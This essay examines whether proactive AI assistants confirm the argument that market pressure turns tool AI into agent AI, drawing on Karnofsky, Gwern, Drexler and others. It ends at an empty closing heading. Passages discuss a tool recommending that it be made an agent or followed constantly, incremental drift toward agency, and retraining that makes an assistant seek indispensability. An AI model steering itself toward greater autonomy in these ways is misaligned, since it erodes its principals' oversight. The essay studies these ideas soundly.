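# Proactive AI products as a test of the claim that markets turn tool AI into agents

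## Tools, agents and services

Proactive AI products are assistants that companies market for their ability to start work unprompted. They begin research that nobody requested and, in some cases, go on to act. Such products have been on the market since 2025, and they bear on an older dispute in AI safety about the form that advanced AI will take. A *tool AI* computes and displays options and leaves every action to a person, while an *agent AI* carries out the actions it selects. One side of the dispute makes the market-pressure argument, which holds that competition and user demand will replace tool AI with agent AI. An assistant that starts work by itself seems at first to confirm this argument.

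Is an assistant still a tool if it does work nobody asked for but leaves the decisions to its user? Suppose a buyer at a small firm is meeting a supplier at nine in the morning. Overnight, an assistant with access to her calendar and email finds the meeting, goes through last year's correspondence, looks up the supplier's published prices, and writes a page on two ways she could handle a late delivery. She finds the page at breakfast, though she didn't ask for it. The assistant has sent nothing and bought nothing, and she still decides what to do about the supplier.

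It displayed some options and stopped, as a tool does. But what most people call a tool also waits until someone uses it.

### Two sets of instructions

The distinction between tool and agent goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2012 he published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained at length why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. As Karnofsky understood it, the institute pictured a machine far more intelligent than any human, with the power to reshape the world to maximise a utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is). If such a machine is coming, nearly everything depends on writing the right function. Karnofsky objected that this picture left out the way most software already works.

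His example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The driver still drives the car, even though the program is far better at planning routes.

Karnofsky then stated the difference generally as two sets of instructions. In these, D is the data the system has, and P is the quantity it is to maximise, such as speed of arrival for a route.

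- **Tool:** (1) Calculate which action A would maximise P, given D. (2) Summarise the calculation for the user: what A is, what would probably happen along the way, which other actions also score well.
- **Agent:** (1) Calculate which action A would maximise P, given D. (2) Execute A.

Step 1 is the same in both, so intelligence doesn't separate tools from agents. A system could be superhuman at step 1 and still be a tool. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can also choose which step 2 to attach. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, gave its answers aloud on *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score beside each. Putting the route calculation inside a self-driving car produces an agent, though the route may be identical.

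Karnofsky thought the tool version much safer because nothing in it instructs the program to make P large in the world, so there is no reason to expect the summary to mislead. Others were less sure that having a human at the end of the process adds much safety. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, pointed out that people check a tool's answers less the more they use and trust it. The buyer who reads her page at breakfast may simply do what it recommends. The assistant is still a tool by Karnofsky's definition, which depends on who takes the action, not how much thought she gives it.

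The overnight case also raises some doubt about the phrase "given D", because the assistant looked things up as well as calculating from data it already had, and looking things up is an action. Karnofsky had already addressed a version of this objection. A tool in his sense takes D as fixed, but it may have a few simple actions, settled in advance as safe, for fetching more data. He mentioned calls to Google's programming interface. If other data would help, the tool reports what it would collect and why. Searching the web and opening old emails fit that allowance fairly well if someone approved them beforehand, but writing to the supplier for a quote doesn't. The permitted kind of work is *read-only research*, which gathers and summarises information but changes nothing outside the system. The limits of the category can also change. Karnofsky added that developers could widen the allowance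 over time by dropping particular steps of human review once experience in that domain had shown the process to work.

The assistant chose to research the supplier, when it could have chosen the buyer's overdue tax return, and it acted on that choice at once. It therefore seems to have acted as an agent in choosing what to research and as a tool in responding to the late delivery. Whether an assistant is a tool or an agent depends on which actions are in question, and for one with access to someone's email and money, the actions that matter most are those with effects outside the system.

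### Initiative

*Initiative* means starting a piece of work without a request for that particular piece of work. Karnofsky's two sets of instructions don't address it. Both begin with a calculation, and neither specifies what triggers the calculation, which could be a typed question, a clock or an incoming email. They differ only in what happens to the answer.

Karnofsky's definition of a tool doesn't require it to wait for a request. This is easy to miss because his examples (Google Maps, Google Search, Siri, the chess program Rybka) mostly sit idle until somebody uses them. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* took it that "all tool-mode systems are basically question-answering systems". But a system can start work on request or unprompted, and can finish by reporting to the user or by acting, and all four combinations exist.

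| | Displays the result | Executes the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts on request** | A map program, asked for a route | A self-driving car, given a destination |
| **Starts unasked** | The overnight briefing | A program that restarts a failed server at 3 a.m. |

Agents in the top right-hand cell act only when given a command. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a very powerful system of this type a *genie*. It carries out a high-level command and "then pauses to await the next command". Bostrom contrasts it with a *sovereign*, which has an "open-ended mandate" to act in the world in pursuit of large and possibly very long-term aims. A genie might do enormous damage in carrying out a command, even though it has no initiative between commands. The overnight briefing does have initiative, but can do very little by itself.

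In practice, initiative and execution tend to arrive together. Another commenter under Karnofsky's post, a systems administrator, said the usual routine is to write a program that answers a question and, once it does so reliably, give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. Often that means running it as a daemon, a program that works in the background without anyone calling it up. The administrator saw the move from question-answerer to tool to agent as a natural progression in automating any process, but admitted that it had taken long experience and many errors to learn to build such programs without their making a mess. This account is some evidence that the two properties go together, but it is weak evidence about consumer products, because the administrator already understood the process, wanted to hand it off, and would be the one to clean up afterwards.

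The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf a system works. Requests come from the principal, as does the authority to act without one. In the example, the principal is the buyer, or perhaps her employer, if the firm bought the assistant and decided what it was for. The term comes from law and economics, where an "agent" is anyone who acts for a principal. This older sense of "agent" differs from Karnofsky's. An estate agent who only shows people houses is an agent in the legal sense but rather like a tool by Karnofsky's test.

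Work can be only partly "unasked" if the principal has already requested it in general terms. Suppose the buyer told the assistant in March to keep her prepared for meetings. That would be a *standing goal*, an aim the principal gives once that authorizes many later pieces of work. The briefing would still show initiative, because she didn't request that particular briefing, but the assistant would hardly be acting without her authority.

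### Services and the unified agent

Karnofsky sorted systems by who takes the action. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was more interested in the scope of the task. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed thinking about advanced AI in terms of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client. Services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", so an *AI service* is a system that performs a task within those limits.

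The bounds apply to the task and the resources the system may use for it, not to the system's knowledge. Drexler's favourite example was machine translation. A translator turns text in one language into text in another and has no goal beyond the passage it is translating. It needs some knowledge of chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well, and a good deal of knowledge about people to translate a novel well. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of the report concludes that even superintelligent translation would count as a service. The overnight briefing can also count as one, because it concerns one meeting, uses at most a night's computing, and is no longer useful after nine o'clock.

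Programs routinely call one another, and Drexler's report uses "client" for the calling program as well as for a person. A calendar program could call a research program on the evening before each meeting, for example, and the research program would then be answering a request that no human had made. The system would appear to the buyer to take initiative, even though it consists only of a clock and programs that respond when called.

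*Comprehensive AI services*, or CAIS, is Drexler's model in which general capability comes from many services of this kind, with agents as one kind of product among them. The collection can become general because it includes services that develop new ones. When no existing service covers a task, the development services build one by training a new system or combining old ones. In an earlier talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler explained that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and that he had avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent.

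The future forecast in CAIS includes agents. When a questioner at the talk asked at what point services turn into agents, Drexler replied that "many services are agent-services". His working definition of an agent was a system that is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world, and he gave autonomous cars as an example. A car that drives to the address its passenger chose and then stops is an agent by Karnofsky's test and a service by Drexler's, and these classifications are compatible because the two tests measure different things.

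Drexler argued against the assumption that advanced AI must take the form of a *unified agent*, a single system that pursues open-ended, long-term goals across many domains. LessWrong's short reference entry *AI Services (CAIS)* similarly contrasts bounded results in bounded time with open-ended goals over an unbounded period. The unified agent in Drexler's report can usually also rewrite and improve itself. An assistant without that ability could still fit the definition if, for example, it set out to raise its buyer's standing in her trade over the next twenty years and managed her correspondence, savings and friendships to that end.

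Drexler held that unified agents would offer little practical value beyond what services could provide. But he granted in his report that people could combine services to produce the behaviour of a unified agent, that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody will probably build an unsafe agent unless others actively prevent it. So whether a given assistant is a bounded service or part of something larger can be a matter of degree.

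The number of underlying models doesn't settle the question either. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that specialised AI services now depend on a few firms that train very large general-purpose models. It treats this as a major revision to Drexler's picture, but one consistent with it. The consistency is easier to see if one separates what a service does from how it is implemented, as Drexler did throughout. The same model can translate a letter and later prepare a briefing without carrying any purpose over from the first job to the second.

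One of the services Drexler listed in the 2018 talk comes close to a proactive assistant. It interacts with a person, learns what that person wants, and carries out plans on their behalf within the law. He added that people would want the system to give them options before it took important actions. This would now be called an *approval gate*, a point at which the system must get the principal's consent before it acts.

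Proactive products can therefore be read in two ways. On the first, they are a stage in the replacement of tool AI by agent AI, in which companies have stopped waiting for a person's request and will eventually stop waiting for the person's decision too. Gwern makes the economic case for expecting this, and *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says more briefly that laboratories are trying to build agents because their users want them.

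On the other reading, companies have attached a trigger to a set of bounded services, some of which display results and some of which take actions. Software could then commonly start tasks without being asked, without any single system pursuing open-ended goals of its own.

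## The argument that market pressure turns tools into agents

The fullest statement of the market-pressure argument is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The "want" is a figure of speech. The pressure falls on people, who decide what to build, what to buy and how much to let it do, and the essay offers four reasons why they will keep choosing agents:

1. People want outcomes, not advice.
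2. As AI gets faster, the human in the loop becomes the slowest step.
3. An agent can do whatever a tool can do, and more.
4. A system that chooses its own data and computation becomes more intelligent than one that doesn't.

Gwern concludes that people will systematically prefer agents to tools "unless they're considerably worse". Gwern allows that regulation, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop adoption in some places, "but the pressure will always be there". The claim is therefore about a tendency, and a tool that people still use today doesn't refute it, because the agent version may still be poor or illegal. It would count against the claim if customers kept choosing tools in a market where good agents were legal and cheap.

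### Outcomes and advice

Gwern illustrates premise 1 with a stock trader, a drone and a driver. Traders want to make money, not to get excellent advice on which stock to hold for the next few microseconds. A drone that reports where Osama bin Laden was an hour ago is much less useful to an army than one that kills him on sight. A driver would like to reach the destination without driving there. The trading advice and the drone's report go out of date before anyone can use them, while the driver could still use directions but would rather not drive.

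Often, though, customers don't know exactly which outcome they want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) considers the instruction to take $10,000 and build an app that brings in $100,000 a year. The instruction doesn't specify whether the customer would accept an app that is legally questionable or one that collapses after six months, and she may not know until she sees a proposal and dislikes it. Advice then helps her work out what to ask for, and a system that skips it may deliver an outcome she never wanted.

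*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people who used AI for parts of their work with people who relied on it for entire tasks. Partial use made people 24.3% faster than workers without AI, while handing over the whole task made them 17.7% slower because they spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's drafts. This fits Gwern's exception better than it contradicts premise 1, since the workers wanted finished work but got work that needed repairs. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 17.7% slowdown is weak evidence about today's products.

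People may even prefer AI that slows them down. Liang discusses a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on their own projects. AI tools made them 19% slower, yet they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. When METR attempted a follow-up in 2026, the experiment became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI. Perhaps the tools had become useful enough to justify this, or perhaps the developers were still misjudging them. The market-pressure argument holds in both cases because customers choose products based on what they believe about them, so Gwern's exception should probably read "unless they *seem* considerably worse".

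### The slowest step

Premise 2 relies on Amdahl's law, a result in computer architecture that Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. Suppose a fraction *p* of the time a job takes goes to one part of it, and somebody makes that part *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

S can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however large *s* becomes. Gwern applies this to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the software can at most double the trading program's speed. As the software improves, the human accounts for a growing share of the remaining delay. At some point the firm gains by replacing the human, even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

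The human may also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders, but later they mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' own mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Chess players could discover this because every game ends in a score. A firm that asks people to review contracts or letters has no such score, so it may never learn whether its reviewers help.

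In Gwern's argument, the human is an overseer who checks and approves. But people are also needed at the start of a task, to notice that it needs doing and say what it is. A hypothetical job might take a person 100 minutes: 8 to notice the need, 12 to specify what would meet it, 70 to do the work and 10 to review the result.

| | Notice | Specify | Execute | Review | Total minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
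| **All by hand** | 8 | 12 | 70 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| **Execution 10 times faster** | 8 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 37 | 2.7 |
| **Execution 100 times faster** | 8 | 12 | 0.7 | 10 | 30.7 | 3.3 |
| **The same, without review** | 8 | 12 | 0.7 | 0 | 20.7 | 4.8 |
| **The same, with review but no request** | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 10 | 10.7 | 9.3 |

Here *p* is 0.7, so faster execution alone can never speed up the job by more than 3.33 times. Making execution 100 times faster speeds up the job by 3.3 times. Noticing and specifying then take 20 of the remaining 30.7 minutes, about 65%, while execution takes 2%. Making execution another ten times faster would save 38 seconds.

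A company that wants to sell a further improvement has to reduce the time a person spends on the task. It can give the system more autonomy by letting it act without review, or more initiative by letting it start without a request. With these numbers, initiative saves twice as much time as autonomy. The ratio depends on the numbers, but whenever execution takes almost no time, the person's remaining work takes up nearly all of the total.

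This extension from autonomy to initiative is an inference that isn't in Gwern's text. It seems fair because, under Amdahl's law, a slow human step limits the speed of the whole job whether it comes at the beginning or the end.

At least one company reasons about its products in much this way. OpenAI's *Harness engineering*, written by a team that had built a product with coding agents, calls human time and attention its "one truly scarce resource". Alexander Embiricos, who leads product on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, went further in an interview for Lenny's Newsletter, *Why humans are AI's biggest bottleneck (and what's coming in 2026)*, which covers human typing speed as a bottleneck and a vision of AI as a proactive teammate that people don't have to prompt. The Daily Star's *Human typing speed is slowing AI progress* reports that Embiricos meant both writing prompts and manually reviewing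 the AI's work. Although Embiricos sells a coding agent and so has an interest in finding that customers are the bottleneck, these remarks show that people who build AI products make this inference too, not only theorists.

### The cost of review

The last row of the table is based on the doubtful assumption that reviewing unrequested work takes no longer than reviewing requested work. People know what to look for in work they specified, but with unrequested work they must first figure out what it is and why it was done. If review rose from 10 minutes to 30, the total would return to 30.7 and initiative would save no time.

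Liang treats the same trade-off more formally. The model represents a task as a long series of decisions, and a person spends effort specifying them, checking the output and correcting errors. An agent that can infer what the person wants reduces the effort of specifying. If specifying one decision takes one unit of effort, total human effort per decision in Liang's simulation falls from 1.05 units when the agent infers nothing to 0.15 when it infers 90% of the person's intent and 0.06 when it infers 99%. Liang fixes checking at 0.05 units, so it makes up most of the final 0.06. These results follow from the model's assumptions and not from data on real work, but they show how an agent that guesses well could replace most requests while people still review its output.

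Dropping review is risky when jobs are long. Liang calculates that if each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step job succeeds only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the job succeeds less than 1% of the time, and a person who wants the work between checks to be at least 80% reliable must check every four steps.

People also review badly when they are busy. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) argue that fast first drafts can lower the average time per task while slowing the whole workflow, because some errors slip past review and come back as time-consuming rework. As the queue grows, reviewers rationally let riskier work through unchecked, when checking matters most. AI can rescue an overloaded workflow only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks, and only if review plus expected rework takes less human attention than doing the tasks by hand. A proactive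 assistant could make this problem worse because it adds drafts to the queue whether or not its user has time for them.

Premise 2 therefore establishes that human attention becomes scarce, but not how people will respond. They may remove the human, as Gwern expects, or use the attention more carefully. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on software developer Martin Fowler's site about the OpenAI team's account, argues that a good set-up for coding agents should direct human input to where it matters most and needn't eliminate it. Much depends on whether a machine can do the checking. Tests can check routine code, so both autonomy and initiative should arrive early in that kind of work, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a letter to a supplier has the right tone.

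The table also leaves out tasks that people would not otherwise do. If the buyer in the earlier example never thinks of looking up her supplier's prices, she spends no time on it, so an assistant that does it for her adds a task rather than speeding one up. Adding tasks could be the most valuable thing a proactive product does or a steady source of clutter, and Amdahl's law provides no way to tell which.

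### Can an agent do everything a tool can?

Gwern offers a proof of premise 3 that the essay calls trivial. An agent can always decline to act and only report, as a tool does. It therefore does as well as the tool where actions don't help, and it can do better where they do. In general, if the tool's options are a subset of the agent's, the agent's best option is at least as good as the tool's.

This is true of the best options, but the system may not pick them, so Gwern attaches two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by experimenting. Neither condition is easy to meet in someone's inbox. The buyer's assistant might need to send a fair number of unwise emails before it learned which ones to hold back, and she might not keep it that long.

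A customer also benefits from what a tool can't do. If her assistant can't send email, she never has to wonder whether it sent one. Adding a sending function makes the assistant more capable, but she may reasonably consider it a worse purchase. Premise 3 shows only that agents can achieve more than tools, so the claim that customers will pay for the difference has to rest on premises 1 and 2.

### Learning by choosing

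Gwern considers premise 4 more important than the economic case. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to think and which examples to learn from should learn more from the same resources. Suppose a program must learn the highest price the buyer will accept. If it is told whether she would accept randomly chosen prices, it needs on the order of 100 examples to get within 1% of the answer. If it can choose which price to ask about next, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs only about seven. In Gwern's notation, the number of examples needed for an error of ε drops from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε).

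Most of the choices on Gwern's list are of this inward kind, such as which part of an input to attend to, when to stop computing, and which pictures to train on. A laboratory could use all of them to build a system that only displays its answer. Similarly, a program that has learned the buyer's limit doesn't need to be able to place an order.

The outward cases are stronger. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games of Go, then became superhuman by playing against itself. A robot arm learns very little about gripping an object from recordings of random movements, since hardly any of them end in a grip. It has to try something, see the result and try again.

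Even so, training a system through action doesn't determine what the finished product is allowed to do. YouTube switched its recommender from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for the results of its choices. According to Gwern, the work's lead author claimed that this was YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. But the recommender still only displays videos for a person to click on, so it remains a tool by Karnofsky's test.

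Gwern argues that even Google Maps may be a "secret agent", because Google presumably tests variations on its users, sees which ones raise usage and advertising revenue, and adjusts the product. Drivers follow the routes, which changes road traffic, and the results return to Google as data. This is a useful warning about proactive products, because a company could tune an assistant that only writes briefings to write whatever keeps users opening them. But this use of "agent" is very broad, since it would also cover a supermarket that rearranges its shelves according to last week's sales.

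### The intelligence forklift

In May 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak published *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, which questions where an agent's intelligence comes from. A weak person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, so it makes sense to attribute the strength to the person and the machine together. Barak suggested treating language models the same way. A model trained to predict text has no goals of its own, but it can supply intelligence to any number of agents that have goals.

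Barak's evidence was that a developer can't take trillions of training steps if the model has to act and wait for a reward at each one, whereas predicting existing text requires no waiting. A stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would therefore be a huge predictive model, accounting for 99.9% of the computation, with a small amount of further training and instructions to make it an agent. Barak concluded that many agents with competing aims were more likely than a single dominant one, since they could all use the same models, but added that this might not be any safer.

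Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, agreed in reply that prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency, but pointed out that such a system can "very easily be turned into an agent" and that competition gives people a reason to do it. He also suspected that the claim about computation was either less true or less interesting than Barak thought, depending on what was meant to follow from it. Barak thought the opposite, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

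The 99.9% figure seems a poor guide to whether a system is a tool or an agent. If the thin layer determines which actions the system takes, then adding it turns a tool into an agent, however little computation it needs. A thin layer is also cheap for companies to add, which helps the market-pressure argument. The figure is old too, and laboratories have since devoted a growing share of training to reinforcement learning.

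Barak's point is a stronger objection to premise 4. The language models of 2023 got most of their intelligence from text they had neither written nor chosen. Gwern replies that learning to imitate people's recorded behaviour is a form of reinforcement learning, done in bulk and after the fact. That may be right, but if predicting a fixed set of text counts as learning by acting, premise 4 no longer does much to distinguish tools from agents.

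In the discussion below the post, Barak agreed that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that tools alone might not bring the same economic benefits. Barak and Gwern disagree about whether competition favours one kind of system over another or a division of labour between them.

### A tool that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached a conclusion like Gwern's without appealing to market pressure. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines a tool whose task is to find the best plan for some goal, using only what its owner already has. That includes money, energy, perhaps some influence, and the AI itself. If the AI is very capable, it may be the best of these resources. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

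The plan could be less explicit. It might involve copying the software into another design, or getting the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. In an innocent present-day version, the buyer asks her assistant for the cheapest way to stop missing supplier deadlines, and it suggests that she connect it to her email and let it send the reminders. That may well be the best advice available.

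One commenter objected that someone who tells a tool to do a finite job and stop can expect it to stop. For example, Google Maps doesn't give the route to Timbuktu when asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan can still be one that turns the tool into an agent. This seems right, but somebody has to carry out the plan. The argument also applies only to a tool that includes itself among the available resources, which a route planner doesn't do. Armstrong claimed only that the argument held in a toy case, and said it would take much longer to establish "how much this toy example generalises to real-world scenarios".

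Another commenter asked how anyone would stop people from repeatedly making a tool slightly more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. This is probably the most important problem for commercial products. Armstrong's argument gives another reason to expect those steps, because the tool's own advice may include them.

### How much agents might be worth

If agents are worth a great deal more than tools, the pressure should be strong. RAND, an American research organisation, has published an attempt to put a number on the difference. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can replace them and, from some point between 2026 and 2030, multiply itself. Both use a standard equation for output,

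Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α),

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is labour, and α, set at 0.35, is capital's share of output. In Tool World, L is the number of human workers. In Agent World it is the human workers plus the AI agents, with each agent counting as between one and ten people. Agents also do research, which raises A, and each is worth between one and twenty human researchers. Tools make a human researcher between 10% and 90% more productive.

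Sytsma ran the comparison 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. On average, Tool World's economy grew by 2.0% a year and Agent World's by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% without AI. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. Tool World's economy was larger in roughly 2% of runs, because the agents in those runs were inefficient and short of computing power. Starting self-replication one year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median run.

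These are large incentives, but the model assumes much of what Gwern set out to prove. Sytsma calls the result unsurprising, since only Agent World can outgrow its human population. The model treats every agent as equal to at least one average worker, which excludes the case in which agents are considerably worse. Sytsma notes that existing systems may fall short of that level. The model also assumes that tools raise output only by speeding up research, so an AI tool that lets a clerk process twice as many invoices doesn't directly raise output.

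The model also assumes that developers have solved the problems of safety and control, and that displaced workers cause no disruption. It leaves out rivalry between countries, any explicit limit on energy, and the mixture of tools and agents that actually exists. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts. Even within the model, an economy that hands over less than a quarter of its research to agents gains little, and dramatic growth appears only above 90%. The figures are also for whole economies, whereas a firm choosing software compares its own costs and risks. The RAND estimate therefore indicates how much economies might gain if agents become very good, but offers little evidence that the next step from tool to agent will be profitable for whoever takes it.

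### The record since language models became agents

Proponents think events have supported their argument. Gwern had considered agent-like planning by a tool mostly a theoretical possibility until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents. Within weeks of OpenAI's opening access to GPT-3 in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a computer's command line to see whether it could work by itself. *AGI isn't just a technology* endorses Gwern's argument because agents "can actually do things". *If Anyone Builds It* cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, along with similar announcements from Microsoft and Google. It also cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete has grown exponentially, and argues that longer tasks require more initiative. However, that initiative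 is limited to carrying out a task somebody has assigned and doesn't extend to choosing the task.

Sceptics answer that language models turned out to be surprisingly passive for such intelligent systems. The models respond to a request and then stop, with no apparent drive to do more, and the sceptics don't recall anyone in the debate predicting this. A product that starts work unprompted doesn't prove the sceptics wrong, since a timer may be all that starts it.

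Gwern was right that the market would move toward agents. Companies build and sell agents because they expect customers to want them. Premises 1 and 2 explain this reasonably well. Premise 4 explains it less well, since the models first learned from fixed text and became agents afterwards. But the prediction's success doesn't favor Gwern's view over Drexler's, because Drexler also expected agents to be common and denied only that they had to merge into a unified agent.

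The four premises give reasons to remove people from a task, but none of them requires the system that does one task to take on the next. Gwern's best example of a market driving out human decisions is high-frequency trading, and a commenter under *Tools want to become agents* observed that such programs follow fairly simple instructions and are mostly just fast. Gwern adds in passing that agents "want more agency", and quotes Bostrom, who expects a general system because a modern economy contains too many different tasks, changing too quickly, for anyone to write special software for each.

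## The argument that bounded services can do the same work

Bostrom expected a general system because nobody could write special software for every task, but Drexler thought that AI services could write it. He built this idea into a case against the unified agent that runs through several chapters of his 2019 report. It has roughly five premises:

1. People value an AI system for the tasks it performs, and for how well, how reliably and how cheaply it performs them.
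2. No single task requires every ability, so services can cover all tasks as long as some of them can develop new ones.
3. A unified agent would need the same functions inside it, so it would be no simpler to build.
4. Developers can keep services close to what people want by predicting what people would approve of, and by asking them when the prediction is doubtful.
5. Competition pushes people to hand fast decisions to AI but gives them little reason to hand over strategic ones.

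Drexler concluded from these premises that a unified agent offers "no compelling value". He expected curiosity and long-standing ambition to encourage people to build one anyway, but he thought military and economic competition were more powerful pressures and did not in themselves require one.

Premise 3 is about work that is easy to overlook. In engineering design, for example, a system has to turn a conversation into a specification, generate candidate designs, simulate and score them, and store the good ones for reuse. A unified agent would perform these steps internally, but as Drexler wrote, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." Services would perform the steps separately, where people can inspect them.

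Premise 1 is easier to attack. When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, a reader objected that a system told only to earn money, with hardly any supervision, would be worth an enormous amount to its owner, even if services could do everything it did for the productive economy. The owner would be paying to avoid listing the tasks that earning money involves, such as finding customers and setting prices. Drexler's report had already described "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem.

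### Which decisions people would hand over

Premise 5 is Drexler's most direct answer to the claim that competition removes people from decisions. He accepted the claim for what he called tactical decisions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, where the slower side loses. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time, and it may be unclear what counts as a good result. For these decisions, a person can benefit from the AI's judgement without giving up control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader in a hurry could pick one by instinct.

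People can also choose a strategy slowly and still act on it fast. Drexler's example was American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. The buyer could similarly decide in advance that her assistant may reorder packing tape whenever stock falls below forty boxes.

This is plausible for presidents and chief executives, but most of the decisions an office assistant makes, such as how to answer a routine email, are neither urgent nor strategic. People may hand over such decisions because they aren't worth anyone's attention, which is closer to Gwern's account than to Drexler's.

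Initiative creates a further problem for premise 5. An assistant that looks for things to do also determines which questions reach the buyer, and she can't reject a plan for dealing with a problem she never hears about. Drexler's distinction works only if people recognise strategic decisions when they come up, but in her office the assistant may be the one that recognises them.

### Predicting approval

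A system that does unrequested work needs to estimate what its principal would have said if asked. Drexler thought a model could learn to predict whether people would approve of an action by training on news, fiction, court records and advice columns, which describe what people do and how others react. Developers could improve the model by inviting the public to invent cases that fool it.

Predicting whether someone would approve of an outcome is different from predicting the outcome. A model might correctly judge that the buyer would want a reminder sent about a late order, yet fail to foresee that it will reach the supplier on the day of a funeral. Drexler expected approval models to be good at rejecting plans with objectionable aims, but not at foreseeing accidents. He also thought the criteria for approval might be fairly straightforward for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks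 with broad effects on human affairs.

For doubtful cases, Drexler suggested predicting concern as well as approval. If a system can't predict whether the buyer would approve of something but can predict fairly confidently that she would care about it, it should ask her. This would put an approval gate where it is likely to matter and leave her alone otherwise. The proposal relies on predictions of concern being more reliable than predictions of approval, as Drexler expected. That seems reasonable for payments and private letters, which most people care about, but less so for matters of taste. This buyer may hate having anyone draft letters for her, and a model of people in general won't show that. Drexler treated general models only as a starting point, which advice from users would correct.

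### Initiative from four services

According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Drexler's services "just sit around algorithmically mapping inputs to outputs". Such services could still produce the buyer's overnight briefing, as a proactive assistant would, if a timer started them. Drexler didn't lay out such an assistant, but his report describes parts that someone could use to build one.

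| Service | Input | Output | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | Tomorrow's calendar and recent email | A list of possible needs | After one pass |
| **Approval predictor** | One possible need and the work it would involve | Proceed, drop it or ask the buyer | After one verdict |
| **Worker** | One task, with read-only access and 20 minutes of computing | A one-page briefing | When it finishes or runs out of time |
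| **Checker** | The briefing and its sources | Deliver, return for correction or discard | After two attempts |

At six in the evening, the clock starts the detector, which finds the supplier meeting, a colleague's birthday and the overdue tax return. The approval predictor lets the meeting through and drops the birthday, because the buyer has never marked one. It refers the tax return to her because the work would involve opening her bank statements. The worker writes a page about the supplier. The checker returns the page because one price comes from last year's catalogue, and the worker corrects it. The buyer finds the briefing at breakfast, along with a question about her taxes.

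None of the four services keeps a goal after its task ends. Drexler compared components like these to fixed functions, which turn a given input into an output and can't negotiate with other components or adapt their behaviour to suit those components' purposes. He also argued that strongly optimising a component for a bounded task makes it safer, because developers who want speed and low cost will remove anything the task doesn't need, leaving no spare capacity for pursuing other goals.

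It is harder to say whether the assistant as a whole has an open-ended goal. The clock starts the sequence every evening with no end date, so the assistant works indefinitely, but a street lamp also comes on every evening and has no goal. Choosing tonight's work for its effect on later nights would suggest an open-ended goal, and nothing in this design selects work on that basis. Drexler also pointed out that a system of rational agents needn't behave like one rational agent. There is no standard way to combine the components' preferences, and some components exist to oppose others, as the checker does here.

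Small changes could make a service less clearly bounded. For example, an assistant would be more useful if it remembered that the buyer ignored last week's briefing. Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed Drexler's report in 2019, observed that once narrow software has a memory, it becomes harder to tell whether its goal is still narrow. He was unsure how to classify Siri and Alexa, because their designers had some incentive to give them long-term goals so that they would adapt better to each customer.

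Suppose the company also retrains the detector every month on which briefings customers opened. No component plans beyond the current night, but the retraining favours detectors that keep customers coming back. After a year, the assistant might behave much as if it were trying to make itself indispensable. A developer could also deliberately give the detector an open-ended goal, such as advancing the customer's career.

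### Drexler's own reservations

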